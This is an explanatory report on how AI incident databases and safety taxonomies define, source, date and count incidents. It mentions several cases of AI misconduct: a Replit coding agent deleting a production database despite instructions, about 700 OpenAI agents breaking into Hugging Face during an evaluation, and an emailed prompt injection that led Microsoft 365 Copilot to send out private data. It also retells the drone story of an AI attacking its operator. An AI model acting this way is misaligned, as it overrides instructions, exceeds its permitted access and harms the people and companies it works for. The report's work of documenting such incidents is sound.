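# Evidence standards for AI incident databases and safety taxonomies

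## AI incident databases and taxonomies, and what their counts are used for

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. Typical records describe a robotaxi injuring a cyclist, a facial recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong man, or a court brief citing precedents that a chatbot made up. Near harm means the event would readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. A safety taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting such events, or dangers that have not yet led to one.

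AI incident databases and taxonomies are useful only to the extent that they are grounded in real events. An entry is grounded when a reader can trace it to a specific, dated event and a source that documents it, and a category is grounded when its makers derived it from documented cases or tested it on them. This report examines what grounding requires, why taxonomies written without cases so often look alike, and how compilers can prevent padding, which raises the number of entries or categories without adding any documented event or real distinction. These questions matter because governments, researchers and newspapers quote the totals.

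### Events, feared risks and categories

Each row in a catalogue of events records something that happened to somebody at a certain time, whereas a row in a list of feared risks describes something that somebody thinks could happen, so it has no date. The two can look the same because both are long tables with columns for the system, the victim and the type of harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard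 is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Two November 2026 entries in the monitor (*AIM*) illustrate the distinction. In one, Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of a Chicago law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, and the monitor's software labelled this an incident even though the files were recoverable. The other, a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI could cost the country 800,000 jobs over 15 years, was recorded as a hazard. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a US non-profit, uses "issue" to mean much the same as "hazard".

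People can apply a taxonomy's labels to both actual events and feared risks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) groups current taxonomies by what they classify. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers technical causes and marks each label as known or potential. A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covers consequences and separates observable injury or loss from intangible harm. MIT researchers developed a scheme of seven domains and 24 subdomains to classify risks, and it is now also used to label incidents. A category designed for feared risks may contain no documented events, so its inclusion in a respected scheme is not evidence that such an event has occurred.

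### A report and the entry it supports

In this field, a report is one source document about an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. An entry is the database's own record of the event, with one or more reports attached. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to treat a report as evidence and the entry as a short, normalised account of what the evidence supports.

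Incident 1288 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a typical entry. Scammers allegedly used a deepfake video, fabricated images and fake local news articles to impersonate Lindsay de Sausmarez, the chief minister of Guernsey, and promote a nonexistent investment scheme. Police told residents to disregard the posts. The entry has a title, a date (1 August 2025) and a summary of a few lines, and is based on three reports. A fourth article about the same scam would increase the number of reports but not the number of incidents. The editors use "purported" and "allegedly" in the title because AIID collects public allegations and does not rule on each of them.

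The number 1288 falls in the range that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed as new between November 2025 and January 2026, so the entry was created at least three months after the event. Anyone who counts incidents per quarter has to choose between the event date and the entry date.

### Models in aviation and software security

The idea of an AI incident database came from aviation. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database (AIID), attributes part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to the industry's practice of archiving and analysing what goes wrong. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident" because it raised the risk of an accident. AI databases define "incident" differently. The AIID includes both harm and near harm, while the OECD requires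 actual harm and would probably classify the cockpit fire as a hazard.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Sean McGregor, the machine-learning safety researcher who launched it, described it in the 2021 paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. He could copy the aviation archive, but that archive depends on a law requiring US operators to report to the Federal Aviation Administration. AI had no such law, so the founders had to start from press reports. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, two researchers supplied a first set of links. An assistant, Sam Yoon, drew search terms from those links, opened the promising results on the first three pages of Google and kept those with usable information, leaving out any that were hypothetical, academic or without real harm. The database's staff therefore describe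 the collection as representative of "public incidents" and not of everything the industry knows about.

Software security was the other model, as the AI Incident Database acknowledges on its home page. Security researchers keep two separate lists, CVE, which gives each known software flaw a permanent number, and CWE, which sorts flaws into types. Researchers can revise the types without changing the record of known flaws. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) copies that separation. It also adopts a caution from NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose staff merge multiple reports of the same event and state that the resulting data cannot show how often such events happen overall.

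### Five databases and their sizes

Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what becomes an entry. Most submissions are news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. This is only loosely volunteer work, since the database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports, more than half of each total.

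The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, groups articles about the same event. OpenAI language models then classify the groups as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, write titles and summaries, and check for matching entries already in the database. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and warns that including an article does not mean endorsing it.

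The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is curated by hand and has a wider scope, which includes public controversies and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. Under its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, an event must have become public but need only have the potential to cause harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies AIID's entries by cause, risk domain and severity. It includes no events of its own, so adding its total to AIID's would count the same events twice.

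The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which appeared in September 2026, covers AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools and delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. In 184 of these (38%), a real party suffered harm. Most of the rest are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, so even a careful registry's total is not a count of harms.

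AIID's most recent numbering is in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026), which lists 148 new entries ending at Incident 1618.

| Database | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 incidents | first half of 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIID | entry numbers up to 1618 | end of July 2026 | Atherton |
| AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | first half of 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
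| AIM | about 18,935 incidents and hazards together | newest entries 10 November 2026 | OECD |
| AIR | 487 records | 5 September 2026 | Kumar and colleagues |

When Mengesha and colleagues compared AIM with AIID, AIM had about ten times as many entries, or about six times as many excluding hazards. The two databases differ in how they find events and in what they count as one event, so the ratio does not show which is more complete.

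Each figure in the table also needs some care. AIID's highest number exceeds its count of entries because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates. AIM's total can fall as well as rise. The OECD page showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. The OECD is relabelling its entries from before November 2024 by its current method, which may account for the drop. Over a longer period the total rises steadily, from about 14,652 in early May by an average of roughly 22 entries a day to November. The OECD's methodology gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. AIID's editors added fewer than two entries a day between May and July.

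### Who relies on the totals

AIID's founders wanted engineers to look up how systems like theirs had already failed. The database says its current users include system architects, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public. The OECD launched AIM for governments, to supply real-time evidence for policy and regulation and to prepare for a reporting framework that many countries could share. The OECD says policy makers and researchers around the world now use the monitor widely.

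Regulators have few alternatives. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these duties cover a narrow set of companies and events, and that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), presented for a 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggested a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that someone could investigate. For now, the public record consists mostly of news reports collected in catalogues.

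Journalists and research publishers repeat the databases' counts. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, cited AIID in writing that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. The AI Index Report, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, prints AIID's yearly counts, and Our World in Data (2026) republishes them as a series from 2012 to 2025. Readers of that chart see the yearly totals without the entries behind them. Editors also continue to add old events, so the counts for past years keep changing, as a note to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

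Most of these users want totals that show trends. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in government, industry and research, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. Raw counts are poor evidence of this. A count can rise because people report more readily, because more people use AI, or because each use does more harm, and the total alone does not show which of these is responsible.

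In their worked example, Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm in an estimated 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from around 60% to around 33%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT hold for every chatbot, and their model gives only 59% weight to the interpretation that use grew while harm per use fell. Still, someone with only the harm count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

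The OECD partly corrects for the growth of AI news by dividing by its volume. The number of incidents in its monitor has risen, but the OECD found that their share of all AI-related events was stable, and the monitor's current page describes the share as falling. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise tracks the proportion of coverage that goes to each of 14 themes, such as child safety or cyberattacks. These shares still measure media attention, not harm, and a theme's share can fall simply because another theme became more newsworthy.

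Editors' choices also affect the counts. At least 15 of the 148 entries that AIID gained between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election led him to check the local press, then work backwards through it for cases that foreign outlets had ignored. He warns readers not to take the cluster as a sign of how often such harms occur there.

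## What an event must show to be entered as an incident

An editor has to decide that an AI incident took place before anyone can count or classify it. Version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide for the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated 1 October 2026, sets five criteria for this decision: there is a specific event, the editor can identify an AI system, that system helped cause the harm, there was harm or a credible near harm, and the evidence is adequate. A story that fails any of these normally stays out of the incident collection, though it may go on the separate list of issues. Editors can depart from these defaults where applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair.

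### A specific event and an identifiable AI system

An editor should be able to say what happened, to whom, in what setting and when. A single collision qualifies, and so does a traceable series, such as one group's scam campaign. Forecasts, trends and general criticism of a product do not qualify.

This requirement affects statistical evidence most. Suppose researchers find that a widely sold hiring tool gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. Under the guide, editors would file that finding as an issue until a source identified particular decisions, or a particular group of applicants whom an employer had screened out. The requirement will keep some serious harms out of the incident collection, because discrimination often shows up only in aggregate data and rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. But without it, readers would have no date or victim to check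 and could not tell whether two studies describe the same harm.

The source must contain evidence that an AI capability played a part. A company calling its product "AI" is not enough, and a detection program's result on a suspicious video may not be enough either. The editor does not need to know the exact model. For example, a legal brief full of precedents invented by a chatbot can qualify even if nobody has named the chatbot. The editor should then leave the developer out rather than guess the most popular one.

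### The but-for question

AIID adapts the but-for test that lawyers often use for causation. It asks whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If so, AI was incidental. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employee data because of badly set access controls. This falls outside the database's scope because no AI component caused the exposure, even though a headline might well call it an AI leak.

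The system does not have to be the only or main cause, and it does not have to have malfunctioned. A voice-cloning tool that works perfectly can be used to commit fraud. An entry does not imply that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

The answer to the but-for question depends on how the editor describes the harm. Fraudsters impersonated public figures long before deepfakes existed. In the Guernsey case, some investment scam might have reached residents without AI, but one that used a speaking likeness of their chief minister would not have. Editors will nearly always find that AI made the difference if they describe the harm in fine detail, but often not if they describe it loosely. The phrase "substantially the same way" leaves the level of detail to the editor's judgement.

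The question also produces odd results when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If a screening program rejects an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway, removing the program would not change the outcome, so strictly speaking the program caused no harm, even though it rejected her. The guide partly covers such cases with another criterion, whether the system played an important role in the chain of events.

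Most news reports do not discuss what would have happened without the AI system, so editors have to infer it. The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives some idea of how often that inference is contestable. Kumar and colleagues labelled each record by causal role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or a tester merely drew out a response. They marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable. Among records where the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, or 32% with the debatable records left out. Reassigning every debatable record to make the figure as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. People who agree on what happened in every event could therefore still disagree by up to 15 percentage points about how often agents' actions did harm.

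### Harm, near harm and working safeguards

AIID sets a low threshold for harm. A court filing that a lawyer later corrects, an unjustified account suspension or a short-lived injury to someone's reputation can qualify. Everyday problems, such as a user's annoyance or a product that fails to answer, cannot qualify.

Near harm depends on whether something outside the system prevented the damage. In one of the guide's examples, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage. In another example, a bank employee steps in as a customer is about to send money to a scammer with a cloned voice. This counts as long as a source documents both the attempt and the intervention.

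Events in which a safeguard worked as designed are better left out. Cars brake for pedestrians and chatbots refuse dangerous requests many times a day. If each of these counted as a near harm, the systems with the most safeguards would collect the most entries, and readers could easily mistake the safest products for the most dangerous.

The line is harder to draw when the safeguard is a person, because AIID's definition of an AI system can include human operators as well as software. If a safety driver grabs the wheel of a test car, editors could reasonably treat the driver either as an outsider who prevented a crash or as a safeguard the company put there for that purpose. The exclusion also omits information engineers would want, such as whether a last line of defence had been triggering every week.

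To meet the remaining criterion, evidence, the editor needs at least one source that supports the essential event, preferably an official document or well-sourced independent reporting. The editor must also be able to state any uncertainty without making the record speculative.

### Cases on either side of the line

Whether a chatbot's error counts as an incident can depend on how the output is used. Suppose a chatbot invents a precedent for a lawyer. If she catches it in her draft, AIID's editors would normally treat it as a product error or an issue. It becomes an incident if she files the brief, because the court and the other parties then have to deal with a precedent that does not exist. One of the guide's model titles concerns such a filing, an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

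The same logic applies to software flaws. A paper showing that a class of models is open to some attack describes an issue. The AI Incident Database's earlier definition of an issue also excluded vulnerabilities that nobody had yet exploited from counting as incidents. Once attackers use the flaw against someone, editors can record an incident. A failed attack may still be near harm if it had a real target and only an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented the damage, so a blocked probe does not automatically qualify.

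The number of people affected does not by itself determine whether an event qualifies as an incident. A chatbot outage reported by thousands of users falls outside AIID's scope unless, for example, it interrupts emergency care or causes material financial loss.

A false AI-generated video of a candidate is an incident if it circulates during a campaign and prompts an official complaint. A clearly labelled parody from a satirical account usually is not, because nobody has shown that it deceived or harmed anyone.

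In each of these pairs, the technical fault or feat could be identical. A database that uses this test records consequences, so its entries are little help in estimating how often AI systems go wrong.

### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

AIR includes many events that AIID would list only as issues, and marks which of them harmed anyone. Kumar and colleagues explain the distinction with two events from the summer of 2025. In July, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The event counts as realised harm because a customer lost data.

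A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. The user did not have to click on anything. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an unrelated request and followed the instructions inside. The title of the paper AIR cites calls this a "real-world" exploit. AIR still records it as a demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer. Under AIR's rule, a proof of concept counts as a demonstration even when it targets a live commercial product.

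The registry separately records how each event became known. "In the wild" covers observed attacks and attempts, and a safety failure is an event that no attacker triggered. A responsible disclosure is a report of a flaw in a shipped product, usually made so that the vendor can fix it.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
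| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Overall, 38% of records involved realised harm, but none of the four groups has a share close to that. The overall figure averages events that nearly always did harm with events that almost never did, so it mainly reflects how many of each the registry holds. If researchers published 200 more flaws and nobody exploited them, the share would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer. Individual publishers already affect the figures in this way. Among records of generative systems that acted themselves, 24% involved realised harm, but the share rises to 31% without the records from one security research site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

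How an event came to light does not show whether it did harm, so AIR's curators have to judge the two separately. Eighteen of the in-the-wild records are attempts or attacks with no documented victim. One research demonstration, however, counts as realised harm because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

### Definitions in databases and in law

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI incident is. Definitions still differ, especially on whether harm must have happened. The table compares AIID, the OECD and the AIAAIC Repository with two laws. The wording of the laws comes from Sidhu and colleagues and, for California, from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI legislation.

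| Definition | What it covers | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, "AI incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | Near harm only |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No; the OECD records them as hazards |
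| AIAAIC, "incident" | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Yes, if it could cause harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | Only the deception |

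The two laws define a severe subset of incidents but not the general term "incident". Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident before any harm occurs, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

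A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shows how these tests differ in practice. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack in July 2026, during what should have been an isolated cybersecurity evaluation. The event easily meets AIID's test because it was specific, the agents carried it out and a real company suffered unauthorised access. Yet California said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is consistent with the statute, under which loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury. The reporting duty in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act would not obviously apply either, since it covers providers of high-risk systems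 on the EU market and these agents were being tested.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, and OpenAI have both since found fault with the California law's threshold. Wiener says the governor should have signed his broader original bill. OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

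California's SB 53, now in force, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's emergency services office will produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, which will give databases totals but no individual events to enter. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to decide how to handle incident information, and that it needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents. They credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so its law will probably leave out the same events.

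The EU's rules are less settled. The European Commission began consulting on draft guidance for serious incidents in September 2025, according to its notice *AI Act* (2025), and *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But a week before that date, an amending law took effect and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report incidents depends on the high-risk category, so it may have little practical effect until those dates.

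The OECD draws a simple distinction between incidents, which involve harm, and hazards, which involve potential harm, but in its monitor an event's category can depend on how articles describe it. A language model first labels the event as a whole and then labels each article about it, and the OECD adopts the most common label among the articles. If two of three articles read like warnings, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard, even though the facts haven't changed.

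### Allegations, findings and a story without an event

An entry in AIID establishes that somebody publicly alleged harm, not that the allegation is true. Courts, regulators and investigators may take years to settle that question or never take it up, so editors who waited for a finding would record few events and record them late. Editors instead match their wording to the evidence. They use "allegedly" for a pending lawsuit and for a case that a company settles without admitting fault. When a company admits the event, the editor can state it directly but should stay cautious about disputed causes. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor reports the finding and names the body that made it.

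The totals count documented allegations, some of which will turn out to be wrong. AIR's evidence rule has the same limit. Kumar and colleagues require every record to quote a source, but point out that the quotation proves only that the source made the claim. If later reporting undermines a claim that AI was involved, AIID's editors should revise the entry, and may have to reclassify or remove it.

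An event that never happened does not qualify as an incident, however cautiously the entry is worded. One example comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated mission in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone attacked the operator for getting in its way, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

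The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and on 2 June the society added a correction to its summary. Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it.

The original account looked credible because it had a named speaker with a relevant job, a respected publisher and a detailed mechanism. But it gave no date or place for the exercise, and a simulated death harms nobody, so it would have failed AIID's test even before the correction. After the correction, adding "allegedly" would not have justified an entry, because the only person who had described the test no longer claimed that it took place. AIID also presumptively excludes thought experiments. The drone story is still a fair illustration of how a badly chosen goal could lead a system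 to work against its operator, and it could be included as an example in a list of feared risks.

### Whether to record near harm and hazards

The argument for recording only realised harm is that others can check it, because a death, a deleted database or a court sanction leaves evidence. Identifying near harm requires judging what would have happened next, and two careful editors may disagree. This is a greater problem in law, because a company that faces penalties for failing to report needs to know when it must do so. While SB 53 was a bill, its sponsors narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

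If a database records only realised harm, people can learn about a danger from it only after someone has been hurt, which is a poor way to learn about accidents on the scale that SB 53 addresses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses as a formal part of their safety systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, in keeping with safety science. They reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system, such as a flaw, that has not yet led to an event.

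Wei and Heim also help explain why lawmakers and database editors reach different answers about what counts as an incident. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few systems both spread lessons and hold companies to account. The two aims call for opposing designs, since people are less likely to volunteer a report if it could lead to a fine. A narrow, harm-based trigger makes sense for a reporting duty backed by penalties. Public databases carry no penalties and exist mainly to help others learn, so they have much more reason to include near harm.

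The case for including hazards in the same collection is weaker than the case for near harms. A near harm has a date, a place and somebody who was in danger, so a reader can check most of it. The OECD's hazards only have to be plausible routes to harm, and a diligent compiler could find an almost unlimited number of those. Hazards are worth recording, but they should be listed and counted separately.

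Near harms can share a collection with realised harms if each record is labelled as one or the other, so that users can separate them, as they can in AIR. The number of near harms recorded would still be a poor measure of how often harm was narrowly avoided, because news outlets have little reason to cover a crash that did not happen and companies seldom publicise one. These entries are therefore more useful as individual cases to study than as a statistic.

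## Sources, dates and quotations behind each entry

Readers should be able to check an entry without taking the editor's word for it. Each entry should therefore include a source the editor has opened, the passage that supports the claim, and a date with the reason for choosing it. It should also include a saved copy of the source, in case the original changes or disappears, and indicate how confident the editor is.

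A link to a long report leaves the reader to search for the sentence that supports an entry. Editors can easily neglect to identify that passage because a link looks like enough. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the blogger Willison (2026) built a timeline from the video of a conference talk by OpenAI. He at first wondered whether the speakers had said "training run" when they meant an evaluation. He then linked to the moment in the video, at 10:14, when they made their meaning clear, so readers can check it in under a minute.

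Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database not to treat a search engine's snippet as a source. Editors must also open the source behind any citation, quotation or date that an AI tool supplies.

### Choosing a baseline source

The baseline source is the one on which an editor first establishes an entry. AIID's guide ranks the candidates in this order:

1. A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice, a recall report or a company's disclosure.
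2. An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable address.
3. A specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has published.
4. A firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

If two sources are equally good, editors should use the earliest one that is free to read. Sources closer to the event rank higher because each retelling can introduce a mistake. However, a clear news report can replace a court document as the baseline if ordinary people cannot open or understand the document.

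A source can be good evidence for one fact and poor evidence for another. A police report may establish that a car hit a cyclist without establishing that software was driving. The guide therefore has editors check separately whether a source supports the AI's involvement, the harm and the date. It also warns that an institution can be authoritative about what it did while protecting itself from blame, and suggests pairing official documents with journalism.

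Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, limits his database of AI hallucination cases to court decisions in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. Each entry therefore rests on a primary document that anyone can look up, and a judge has already addressed whether the material was false. But the database leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed or no judge mentioned.

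Public sources of any rank usually show what happened better than why it happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident databases depend on public data, which seldom includes an agent's activity logs or written reasoning. They want developers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request. Gaps would remain even then, because some facts cannot be recovered when logs were inadequate or destroyed, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

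Editors therefore need a way to record that something is unknown. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has an explicit "unknown" value for this. Kumar and colleagues, who compiled it, found nothing in the sources about how any safeguard had performed for 390 of the 487 records. They do not treat this as evidence that there was no safeguard.

### Choosing a date

AIID gives each incident one main date. Editors work down a list of six options and stop at the first one that the evidence supports.

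| Step | Date to use | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The day the harmful event occurred | Dating an event by its press coverage |
| 2 | The day harm first occurred in an ongoing episode | Dating a long-running harm by its discovery, or by the system's launch |
| 3 | The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series | Moving the date whenever a later act in the same campaign comes to light |
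| 4 | The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation | Guessing a start date that no document supports |
| 5 | The first public report of harm | Using a later article that repeats old news |
| 6 | The baseline source's publication date | Leaving the entry without any date |

The first three steps date the harm, while the other three date a reaction to it and so show only that the harm had begun by then. Suppose a hiring tool starts rejecting qualified applicants in 2022 and one of them sues in 2026. If no document shows when the rejections began, the entry goes under 2026 and adds to that year's count. If the complaint gives a start date, editors should use it, because under the guide the date of a lawsuit cannot replace an earlier documented one.

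Atherton and McGregor also advise editors to keep the sentence that ties the event to its date. A document stating that a lawyer filed a faulty motion "with the Court on April 9, 2026" is much better evidence of when the event happened than the date at the top of a news article. AIID's submission form has separate fields for the source's publication date, its download date and the incident date, which makes them harder to confuse.

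Some events do not have a single correct date, so entering one day in a date column would imply more precision than the evidence supports. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care.

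The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which catalogues deadly events in armed conflicts, handles uncertain dates by giving each event a start date, an end date and a code from 1 to 5 for how precisely it is dated. A 1 means the coders know the exact day, and a 5 means they know only a period longer than a month, up to a year. Anyone who wants monthly counts can drop the vaguely dated events. AIID's editors can explain a doubtful date in a free-text note, and should do so at step 4, but users cannot sort or filter thousands of entries by reading notes. A precision code would let them do this and would take little work to add.

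### AIR's evidence rule and quarantine

Kumar and colleagues require each record in AIR to have a web address that they have successfully fetched and a word-for-word quotation from that page establishing the event or the demonstrated flaw. They prefer pages from vendors, researchers, security advisories, courts or regulators. If the original source is unavailable, they accept a secondary report and grade the record medium confidence. The registry has 457 high-confidence records and 30 medium-confidence ones.

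Leads without a retrievable source go into quarantine, a separate list excluded from all statistics. It held 52 leads when the team froze the data for their paper. Counting them would have made the registry 11% larger.

The grades let readers see how much a result depends on second-hand evidence. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved realised harm, compared with 22% of the high-confidence records alone, so the overall finding hardly depends on the weaker sources. But those figures also imply that 11 of the 22 medium-confidence records in this group involved realised harm. Although the numbers are small, excluding second-hand reports here would have removed a disproportionate number of harmful events.

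A high grade mostly means that the compilers traced a claim close to its origin. It does not mean that the claim is probably true, because a quotation cannot show that its source is right. The rule is meant to catch the compilers' own mistakes. A compiler who invents an event will have no page to fetch, and one who exaggerates an event will struggle to find a quotation that fully supports the entry.

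### How ten articles can be one source

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Within days, many other sites carried the news. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reprinted the statement word for word. Mitchell (2026) paraphrased it for a trade publication in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, as did Alger (2026) in *Hugging Face Confirms Data Breach Caused by Autonomous AI Agent*. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, summarised it in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026).

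Hugging Face was the only source for what all five pages reported about the break-in, so if the company had been wrong about the agent, all five would have been wrong too. Alger's headline uses "confirms", which suggests independent verification, but the company was confirming its own account.

Dozens of newspapers may run one news agency's story, or reporters may rewrite one press release, so reports on different websites can easily have the same origin. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues put AIID's collection at more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains, but the number of domains doesn't show how many of the reports are independent. Under AIID's guide, editors should avoid rewrites that contain no new reporting and instead add official documents and later authoritative reports.

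To trace a claim to its origin, an editor can start with attributions such as "the company said", which show where a reporter got each fact and often include a link. If there is no link, the editor can search for an unusual phrase or figure. For example, Hugging Face wrote that the intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets", and Mitchell's article uses the same words. The editor should continue until they reach a person or document with direct knowledge of the event. If the trail ends at an article that names no source, the editor should have less confidence in the claim. Two sources count as independent only if one could be wrong without the other being wrong too.

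Retelling also introduces errors, especially in dates. UpGuard's *Hugging Face data breach* (2026) says the company reported the breach on 20 July, four days after it actually did. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) says one agent was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days before it carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions. Those actions were spread over the whole episode, from 9 to 13 July, and the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside. The newspaper seems to have mistaken the length of the break-in for a delay before the hacking.

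Databases can also copy one another. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on AIID's English summaries for some events in non-English-speaking countries, so an event that appears in both collections may have only one set of evidence behind it.

### Dead links and rewritten pages

Web links can stop working when publishers redesign their sites, go out of business, move old articles behind a paywall or take them down after a complaint. If an entry relies on a link alone, readers can then no longer check it, even if it was accurate.

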